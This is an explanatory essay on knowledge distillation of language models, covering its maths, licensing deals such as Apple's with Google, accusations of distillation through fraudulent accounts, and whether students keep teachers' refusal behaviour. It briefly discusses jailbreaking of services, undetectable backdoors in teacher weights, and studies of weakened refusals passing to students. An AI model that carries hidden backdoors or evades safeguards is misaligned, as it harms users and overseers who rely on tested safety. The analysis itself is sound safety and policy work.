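# Sanctioned distillation: how a student model could inherit verified safety properties

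## How distillation works and what safety training adds to a model

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs or internal signals of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large model's ability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, working with image and speech recognisers and building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Companies now distil language models too. Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that Google distils its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

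Sanctioned distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner permits, whether by internal decision, public licence or a negotiated contract such as Google's with Apple. The owner has usually trained the teacher to refuse dangerous requests and tested that it does. How much of that behaviour the student inherits depends on what the teacher passes to it during training and on which of the teacher's protections are part of the model itself.

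### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in a modern model can run to more than 100,000 entries. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1; a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The software then typically draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the answer a user reads is one of many possible answers.

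In an invented example, a user sends the teacher a dubious request, and the first token of the teacher's reply has a 0.7 probability of being "Sorry", 0.2 of being "Why" (the start of a question back to the user) and 0.1 of being "Sure". Someone who reads a single reply beginning with "Sorry" can't tell that one reply in ten would begin with "Sure".

### Training on the teacher's text

The form of distillation that needs the least access is ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher has written. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, the loss is

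$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's actual words more probable. Often nothing better is on offer: many closed models' programming interfaces do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

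In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Hinton and colleagues derived the push that each training example exerts on each of the student's logits, which at temperature 1 is the target probability minus the student's current one. If the student in the invented case starts by giving each token a probability of one third, the pushes are as follows.

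| Training signal | "Sorry" | "Why" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| One sampled token, "Sorry" | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| One sampled token, "Sure" | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

The student learns from a sampled "Sorry" that "Sorry" is good and everything else is equally bad. From the teacher's probabilities, it also learns that asking a question is twice as likely as complying, and that both are possible. One sample in ten will be "Sure", which pushes the student hard towards complying.

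Averaged over many draws, though, the sampled pushes equal the top row exactly. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that sampled text leads to the same objective for language models in general. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a closely related result for simple statistical models: a student trained on a teacher's probabilities converges to the same solution as one trained on the true labels, but learns faster because the probabilities remove the noise of individual labels. The advantage of logits is therefore efficiency, which still matters for rare behaviour because real training sets are finite and a long stretch of text almost never occurs twice. In the example, ten samples from the teacher have a 35% chance of containing no "Sure".

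Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from the small probabilities in a teacher's output. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, and after a single adjustment to its overall tendency to answer "3", it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. A student can therefore pick up behaviour that its training data contains no example of, though in this case the behaviour was badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted it.

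These experiments used a temperature of 20 because a confident teacher's small probabilities would otherwise be too close to zero to affect training. At a temperature of 2, the example's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

Storing a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position takes a lot of space, so developers who save the teacher's output in advance tend to keep only part of it. The obvious shortcut is to keep the few most probable tokens. In the example, keeping two and rescaling gives 0.78 and 0.22, which trains the student to give "Sure" a probability of zero. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) links this shortcut to over-confident students and avoids the problem by drawing about 12 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution instead. A contract that promises "access to logits" can therefore mean access to the full distribution, the few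 most probable tokens, or a random sample.

### Forward and reverse KL

When the student cannot match the teacher exactly, the choice of loss decides which errors it makes. The standard measures are the two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's $q$:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

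Both versions are zero when the student matches the teacher. The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it becomes large when the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher produces fairly often. This rewards the student for covering the teacher's full range of behavior. The reverse version weights by the student's probability and becomes large when the student produces tokens the teacher would hardly ever produce, which rewards staying within that range even if the student drops parts of it.

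Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) gives the loss for its smaller models as $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so minimizing this loss also minimizes the forward KL.

Two imperfect students of the invented teacher show the difference (natural logarithms):

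| Student | "Sorry" | "Why" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spread out | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The spread-out student is the better copy under forward KL, although it complies three times as often as the teacher, while the narrow student is better under reverse KL. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues for reverse KL because a small student trained with forward KL spreads probability onto text that the teacher would almost never write. This argument favors reverse KL for safety only where the teacher usually refuses. If the teacher refused one time in ten, the narrow student would hardly refuse at all.

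### Matching internal activations

A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's activations, the numbers a network computes in its middle layers. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) built on an early version of Hinton's method and used the teacher's middle layers as "hints". Teacher and student layers usually differ in size, so the method adds parameters $W$ to translate between them. A typical loss is the squared distance $\| W h_S - h_T \|^2$ between the translated student activations $h_S$ and the teacher's $h_T$. One image-recognition student in the paper outperformed its teacher with about a tenth of the parameters.

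A student whose internal activations closely match its teacher's can still behave differently. Song and Zheng describe experiments with teachers and students of different sizes in which the student's activations kept growing more similar to the teacher's, but its accuracy on its tasks eventually collapsed.

### On-policy distillation

All of these methods can train the student on a fixed set of texts that it did not write. After release, the student has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and the teacher's text contains few examples of how to recover from those. In the worst case, the total error from small mistakes grows with the square of the text's length.

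On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it token by token. The loss of Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, is, in outline,

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

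where $y \sim q$ means that the student wrote the answer and $D$ can be either KL. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their basic version with forward KL and found that the best choice varied by task; Thinking Machines used reverse KL. People often run the two ideas together, but who writes the text and which KL to use are separate decisions.

On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, showing that a small model scored 67.6% on a mathematics competition with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

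On-policy distillation requires the teacher's owner to provide longer access more than deeper access, because the teacher has to score new text throughout training. The amount of information the teacher provides can vary a lot. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialist teachers into one student with reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, while *Motif 3* (2026) used one number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student had chosen.

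The single number can show that a token is bad, but it does not identify a better one. Song and Zheng point out that an alternative gets little direct correction if the student gives it almost no probability. A student that never begins a reply with "Sorry" will therefore not easily learn to refuse this way, and would first need some examples of refusals written by the teacher.

A good score from the teacher doesn't prove good behaviour either. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true, but probable behaviour can still be bad. Gu and colleagues found that small students produced repeated phrases that earned high scores, presumably because the most probable continuation of a repetition is more repetition.

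### Pre-training, post-training and refusal

Developers can use distillation at any stage of a model's training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and so acquires language, general knowledge and some reasoning. Some developers then train it further on specialist material, a stage known as mid-training. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, work through problems and decline certain requests.

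Refusal training is part of post-training and commonly has two steps, outlined in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026). First, the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Then people or other models compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely, either by reinforcement learning or by a more direct method that trains on the pairs themselves. The training data should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to limit over-refusal. In the invented example, this training moves probability from "Sure" to "Sorry" on a certain range of prompts, but it doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to comply.

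Many later adjustments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction, $W' = W + BA$, in which $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in $W$. The developer can keep the correction in a separate small file or add it to the main weights.

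Even a change this small can damage the earlier post-training. Thinking Machines trained an already post-trained Qwen3 model on internal company documents, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat data was mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. LoRA did not prevent the loss either. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, brought the mixed-data model back to 83% while preserving its new knowledge. Budathoki and colleagues, using LoRA, found that refusals also weakened in students distilled on entirely harmless data.

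### What lies in the weights and what stays on the servers

The results of pre-training, post-training and LoRA are all stored in the model's weights, a file of numbers that Toner estimates is probably several terabytes for a leading model. Refusal behaviour is stored there too, not in a separate module that a developer could remove and install in another model. Distillation trains a different set of numbers to produce similar outputs on prompts the developer chose, rather than copying the file.

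External safeguards are software and procedures around the model, including classifiers that screen requests and answers, checks on account holders, and monitoring for patterns of misuse. Toner describes the leading American companies' layers of monitoring and prevention as having "mixed success". These safeguards run on the provider's servers, and no form of distillation copies them into the student. At most they affect the training data, because an answer that a filter blocked never becomes a training example, and a partner with direct access to the teacher may receive unfiltered answers. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body, warns that people who distil without permission can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Permission alone does not transfer the external safeguards, so whoever runs the student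 has to build them again.

Filters outside the teacher model also affect what its test results mean. Suppose the teacher complies with 10% of harmful test requests when it runs without a filter, and a filter stops nine in ten of those answers. A test of the whole service would then find an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) of 1%. A student that copied the teacher perfectly but ran without the filter would have a rate of 10%.

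## What counts as sanctioned distillation, and who practises it

The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorized when a company distils its own models or when the teacher is an open model under a permissive licence. Neither case covers distilling a closed model under a contract between two companies. The omission is odd because Google, a founding member of the Forum, agreed such a contract with Apple in January 2026, the month before the Forum published its brief.

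Distillation is sanctioned when the teacher's owner has agreed to let a particular developer train a particular student on specified outputs or internal signals. An owner might allow training on text but not on probabilities, or allow a customer-service model but not a general chatbot. A developer who exceeds those limits is no longer practising sanctioned distillation, even with a signed contract.

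A model owner's failure to object doesn't count as agreement. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a newsletter article by one of the developers of the open Olmo models, says closed providers largely don't enforce their bans on training competing models. It reports that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." If OpenAI never agreed to that distillation, it was unsanctioned, however common the practice is.

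### Hard cases

Suppose a data vendor pays for ordinary access to a closed model, uses it to generate 100,000 answers to programming questions, and sells them. The buyer never accepted the model owner's terms and may not know which model wrote the answers. Training a model on the answers is still distillation, and it is unsanctioned unless the owner allowed the vendor to resell the text for training. Whether the buyer is legally responsible is a separate question. The vendor also has a commercial reason to delete refusals, since customers who want programming answers won't pay for them.

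A student of a student is harder to classify. Interconnects gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to write training data for a small model that converts PDF files into clean text, runs the small model on many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, and so whether OpenAI's permission matters. The simplest approach is to judge each training step separately. OpenAI's permission matters for the PDF converter, and the converter's owner decides who may train on its output. The new model learned mostly from the documents' writers, so there is little reason to expect it to refuse requests as GPT does.

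Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text written by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. Moonshot's licence allows this. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If some of those exchanges went into K2.5, and each step is judged separately, Inkling's training on K2.5 was sanctioned even though K2.5's training on Claude was not. A developer can therefore hold a valid licence for its teacher model and still depend on earlier unsanctioned distillation, which only a provenance record would reveal.

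Customers can also fine-tune a model inside the provider's service, where the provider does the training and keeps the weights. If the customer's staff wrote the training examples, this isn't distillation, because there is no teacher model. If one of the provider's larger models generated them and the provider's terms allow it, this is sanctioned distillation. If the customer uploads answers from another company's model, the provider's consent isn't enough, because the provider doesn't own the teacher.

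### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple and Google's multi-year agreement of January 2026 lets Apple base its own models on Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026). The Information later reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. Apple can fine-tune a version of Gemini and use Gemini to produce smaller models, including ones that run on Apple devices. If "complete access" includes the weights, Apple could use any distillation method, from training on text Gemini generates to matching its activations.

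In June 2026 Apple announced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, run on Apple devices. Two more, one of them for images, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told journalists that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and that they were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. MacRumors quotes Subramanya describing Cloud Pro's quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models", but includes no quote from Subramanya about its training. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* attributes the phrase "distillation-based" to Subramanya, but it is MacRumors' own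 description of the models.

"Outputs" could mean text or probabilities. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, watched the 20-billion-parameter model run on a Mac and found a clue in its tokenizer, which has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. A shared vocabulary makes logit distillation much easier, because the student has a matching token for each of the teacher's probabilities. It is also convenient for other reasons, so it doesn't prove that the outputs were probabilities.

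It is also unclear which Gemini model was the teacher. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the same journalists that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. He was probably talking about the models in Apple's products. But if the teacher was also a version Google doesn't offer to the public, Google's published safety results for Gemini might not apply to it.

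Apple lists four safety methods: a taxonomy of sensitive content, alignment training in many languages, separate guardrail models for particular languages, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) refined by native speakers. It claims "significant progress" but gives no attack success rate or over-refusal rate. In the announcement, Apple doesn't mention Gemini, compare the students' safety with the teacher's, or say whether Google tested the students. It does give figures for quality. Its graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 server model on 8.7%.

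Simon observed some of the guardrails running on the Mac in a separate process, which holds two models of 300 million parameters each, a safety classifier and an image guard. Judging by their names, they screen the user's request. Shortly after a long request, this process took up 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB of memory in use, a substantial share for a device where memory is scarce. The two models are external safeguards, even though they run on the user's own machine, and Apple can update them without changing the main model.

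Apple promised further evaluations in a technical report "later this summer". It had released the previous year's report on July 17 (Apple, 2025). The new report had apparently not appeared by October 25, 2026, when Simon was still relying on the June announcement and the 2025 report, and noted that Apple had published no model card for the 20-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the students kept any of Gemini's safety behaviour, or whether Apple tried to preserve it instead of training the students in safety behaviour of its own.

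### What owners currently permit

Few developers can negotiate as Apple did. Most depend on standard terms, which are restrictive for closed models. According to Interconnects, the terms for the Claude and GPT platforms generally forbid customers to use them to create competing language models. A PDF converter presumably doesn't compete with Claude, but a general assistant built into another product might. Providers have done little to clarify the boundary through enforcement. Before the accusations against Chinese companies in 2026, Interconnects knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

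Some closed providers sell distillation as long as the student model stays on their platform. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced tools that let customers store a large model's answers and fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model on them. That December, Amazon added a service to Bedrock, its cloud platform for several companies' models, that distills a large model into a smaller one from the same family. The customer gets a cheaper model for its task, and the provider doesn't create a competitor.

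Open-weight licences differ on whether they allow distillation. In its 2023 licence for Llama 2, Meta prohibited using the model's output to improve other large language models. It allowed this with Llama 3.1 in 2024, provided that developers who distribute the resulting model put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly allowed distillation.

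Developers use such permissions heavily. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones.

| Form of permission | Example | What the student's developer can train on | Where the student runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision | Google's Gemini Flash | Anything, including activations | Google's choice |
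| Public licence | Inkling, trained partly on Kimi K2.5's text | Anything, if the weights are public | Developer's choice |
| Cloud service terms | OpenAI's 2024 tools | The teacher's text | Provider's servers |
| Negotiated contract | Apple's models | Whatever the contract allows; for Apple, reportedly complete access to Gemini | Apple devices, Apple's servers and Google's cloud |

Developers who distil under a public licence have the most technical freedom but get the least help from the teacher's owner. The owner usually doesn't know who is training on the model, so it can't share its private safety tests or check the student. In a cloud service, the provider can do both, and can also keep its own filters around the student. A negotiated contract could resemble either arrangement, depending on its terms.

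### The dispute over unsanctioned distillation

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House issued a memorandum in April, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign in June, and a US government advisory followed in September.

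Chinese critics see the accusations as an attempt to hold back competitors. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. That argument doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Interconnects addresses them and agrees that some Chinese labs are hacking or jailbreaking American services, but argues that this should be called "jailbreaking or abuse" so that it doesn't discredit ordinary distillation.

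It is also unclear how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that contribution, since a student model might learn more from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges than from several million repetitive ones.

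### Proposals for a licensed route

If American companies lose from covert distillation and American start-ups can't distil legally, labs could sell permission to distil their models. Sequoia Capital proposes "controlled teacher access", in which leading labs would sell training rights to verified companies in the West and allied countries. The buyers could publish their students' weights or keep them private. The teacher might be somewhat older than the lab's best model. The rights would cover defined capabilities, and the seller would meter and audit how buyers used them. The most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities could be excluded. TechCrunch reported on September 11, 2026, that Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, had called for an "American distillation regime".

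Sequoia and Y Combinator would both gain from this, because the companies they fund would be natural buyers of cheap, capable students. Sequoia was also an early investor in Reflection, one of the open-model developers that its essay praises, and has invested in OpenAI, which would be a natural seller. The proposal therefore comes from people who stand to profit from the sales and wouldn't have to vouch for the students, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

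Sequoia's case begins with dependence on Chinese models. It cites figures that put derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen at 1% of new open-model adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, and points to Inkling as evidence that American labs now also use Chinese models as teachers. The trend seems real, though the share of adaptations measures what people experiment with and is weak evidence of what businesses rely on.

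It then argues that this dependence is dangerous. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did, American products would keep working but fall behind. Even someone who has a model's weights can't prove that they contain no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. I find the access argument a more persuasive reason for licensing, because a company might also be unable to rule out hidden behaviour in an American teacher.

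Post-training normally takes a lot of expensive trial and error, and imitating a strong teacher replaces some of it, so a teacher is worth paying for. Sequoia concedes that distillation doesn't explain all of the Chinese open models' lead, and also credits their developers' strong researchers and substantial compute.

Finally, Sequoia claims that enforcement will slow covert distillation but won't end it, and that a ban therefore mostly hurts companies that obey it. Anthropic's more recent *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) weakens this claim somewhat, with early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. But the same cut to February's 16 million exchanges would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, at least as many as in the whole DeepSeek campaign.

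One objection is that nobody should need permission to distil a model. Sequoia itself points out that leading labs trained their own models on other people's text from the open web. Interconnects describes distillation as a standard technique that academics and small companies depend on, and warns that new rules would burden them more than the Chinese labs. This is a strong argument against making licences compulsory but a weaker one against offering them, because a willing owner can supply things that a developer can't get from a public service, such as token probabilities and the prompts the owner used to test the teacher's refusals.

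Others may worry that licences would spread dangerous capabilities, especially if buyers can publish the students' weights. Sequoia would address this by withholding the most sensitive biological and cyber skills, but these are hard to separate from the skills buyers want. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding ability could increase cybersecurity risk, and that scientific reasoning may matter for chemical and biological weapons. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns both targeted coding, which suggests that a licence that excluded it would attract few buyers.

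The labs may also refuse to sell to rivals. Google's deal with Apple shows that a lab will sell to a large company whose main business is elsewhere, but a start-up that plans to publish a cheap substitute for the teacher is a much less attractive customer. Selling only older teachers would reduce both the threat to the lab and the value to the buyer: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Sequoia anticipates a refusal and suggests that the government could make access a condition of major federal AI contracts. A lab might still sell willingly if it accepts the investor and writer Kevin Xu's argument, reported in Interconnects, that companies which rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

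### Whether permission preserves safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument against unsanctioned distillation is that the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American models. It published no measurements of any student to support this. The claim is plainly true of external safeguards, but it is equally true of Apple's students. It is plausible for refusal behaviour, because the campaigns collected examples of coding, reasoning and tool use, which contain few refusals. How far refusal weakens would have to be measured, and it also depends on what safety training the student's developer adds.

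By October Anthropic had reworded its claim slightly, saying that illicit distillation lets developers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". This version is easier to defend because it concerns the work a developer skips after distillation and doesn't require any claim about what the student loses during it.

Permission alone doesn't change what a student model inherits. If two developers start from the same base model and train on the same million coding exchanges with the same settings, their students will be the same model, with the same attack success rate, even if one developer had a licence and the other used stolen accounts. Any refusals missing from the data will be missing for both.

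Permission makes it possible to train the student differently. The licensed developer can ask for the teacher's refusals as well as the code it writes, have the teacher score the student's own answers to dangerous requests, and run the owner's safety tests on the result. It can also avoid the countermeasures that Anthropic is developing to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit training. The owner can refuse to let the student go on sale until it passes the safety tests. These steps take effort and money, and a developer that wants only a cheap programming model has little reason to take them voluntarily, so the contract would have to require them. Apple and Google have not published their contract.

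## What it means for a student to inherit a verified safety property

Before two companies can agree that a student must keep its teacher's safety behaviour, they need to define that behaviour precisely enough to test. "Gemini is safe" is too vague. A safety property specifies a behaviour, a range of inputs, a threshold and a way of measuring the behaviour. An invented example is that the model gives usable help in at most 2% of attempts when someone asks how to make a chemical weapon in a single English message, as judged by named graders on a named set of 1,000 requests. Changing any of the four parts makes it a different property, so a model could meet this one and still fail the same test in Swahili.

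Published results often leave out some of these parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card (a developer's summary of a model and its tests), reports that violations of its content policies on text prompts fell by 8.14 percentage points compared with the previous version, while unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points. The card doesn't give the starting level for either figure, so a partner distilling this model couldn't tell what its student had to match.

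"Verified" also means less for language models than it does elsewhere in computing. For small networks, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) describes safety verification as checking whether any input in a given set leads to an unsafe output, so a single counterexample is enough to fail. Developers of language models test a sample of requests and estimate a rate, so a property is verified if its measured rate on that sample met the threshold.

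### Inheritance and its causes

A student inherits a safety property if it meets the threshold for that property because of the transfer from the teacher, and would not have met it otherwise.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) trained students on harmless answers from two safety-trained chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The students then complied with 2% and 6% of harmful test requests, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. But the students had apparently started from the same safety-trained models as the teachers and could already refuse, so the similar rates don't show that they inherited this behavior through distillation.

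To isolate the effect of the transfer, König and colleagues weakened the teachers' refusals, trained new students on the weakened teachers' harmless answers, and calculated

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

where each term is an attack success rate. The most heavily weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of requests and its student with 60%, so the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama it was 0.32. Here the inherited trait was a harmful one, but the same comparison would work for a safety property: train one student on the safe teacher and another on a version of the teacher without the safety training.

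Even plain agreement between student and teacher needs a control, because two models can agree without either having learned from the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of two independently trained classifiers that are right 75% and 95% of the time, and so must agree on at least 70% of inputs. They therefore distil a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student does. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or beat the accuracy gains credited to distillation. Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation can also weaken refusal.

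The reason a student passes its safety tests matters for predicting how the next student will behave, though not for deciding whether to release that one. If the student's refusals came from its base model, a developer who switches to a different base model may lose them, however good the teacher is.

A student can't inherit external safeguards, so its developer needs the teacher's test results with the filters off.

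### The argument from average agreement

Showing that a student matches a verified teacher does not replace testing the student, because common measures of the match can miss differences on harmful inputs. Stanton and colleagues use two such measures, the share of inputs on which both models' most probable answer is the same and the KL divergence between their predictions. Both are averages over all the test inputs, and few of the inputs a model ordinarily receives are harmful.

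Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. The teacher refuses 98% of the harmful prompts and the student refuses 50%, and they behave identically on everything else. On harmful prompts, the refusal decision contributes a forward KL of

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.50} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.50} \approx 0.6 \text{ nats}$$

(a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

| Gap between teacher and student | On harmful prompts | Over all prompts |
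|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 48 percentage points | 0.048 percentage points |
| Forward KL from the refusal decision | 0.6 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| Reverse KL from the refusal decision | 1.3 nats | 0.0013 nats |

In a million prompts, the teacher complies with 20 harmful requests and the student with 500. The two still agree on about 99.95% of prompts, so a developer who saw only the agreement rate would probably call the distillation a success.

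Many training losses also average over the tokens in each answer. If answers are 200 tokens long and the first token determines whether the model refuses, the forward KL falls to about 0.000003 nats per token. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) ran into this problem in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* when they tried to use KL divergence to identify a student's unsafe answers. They found the average over all tokens too noisy to separate those answers cleanly, which they attributed to only some tokens mattering for safety.

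In at least one published case, overall statistics hid a student's failure to inherit a property. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, tested whether small students of the language model BERT kept the teacher's confidence in its classifications. On one task, judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, the overall spread of confidence was similar in both models, but the differences on individual inputs exceeded the limit they had set. Students kept the property on three of six tasks. On the other three, Vengertsev and Sherman restored it without losing accuracy by adjusting the training settings, which they could do only because they had measured the property directly.

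### What a valid version would have to assume

One repair is to demand much closer average agreement. If harmful prompts are a share $h$ of all prompts and the average KL is $\varepsilon$, the KL on harmful prompts could be as high as $\varepsilon/h$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far apart two distributions with a given KL can be, then gives

$$|\text{gap in refusal rate on harmful prompts}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2h}}$$

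The average KL would have to be below 0.0000002 nats, about 3,000 times lower than in the example, to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point when 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. For a kind of attack that makes up one prompt in a million, it would have to be 1,000 times lower still. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a small gap either, because a student that agrees with its teacher on 99.9% of prompts could still comply with every harmful request.

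Real students don't come close to this level of agreement. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student with an identical architecture, which could in principle have copied it perfectly, but the two agreed on well below 99% of new images. They also found poor agreement when they distilled a model that classified film reviews. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100% for other students too. Modern language models may do better, but their disagreement rate would have to be several orders of magnitude lower.

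The other way to repair the argument is to compare the two models only on the inputs the property covers. If the property requires refusing at least 95% of a stated range of harmful requests and the teacher refuses 98%, the student's rate can be up to three percentage points lower and still meet the requirement. The argument is then valid if the teacher's result is sound, both results come from the same graders and settings, and the range covers what the student's users will ask, which may well differ between a phone assistant and a programming tool.

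But someone has to give the student the harmful requests and count its refusals to find out whether it is within three points. This test would be just as informative if the teacher had never existed. The teacher's owner can still help by supplying the requests, the graders and a sensible threshold.

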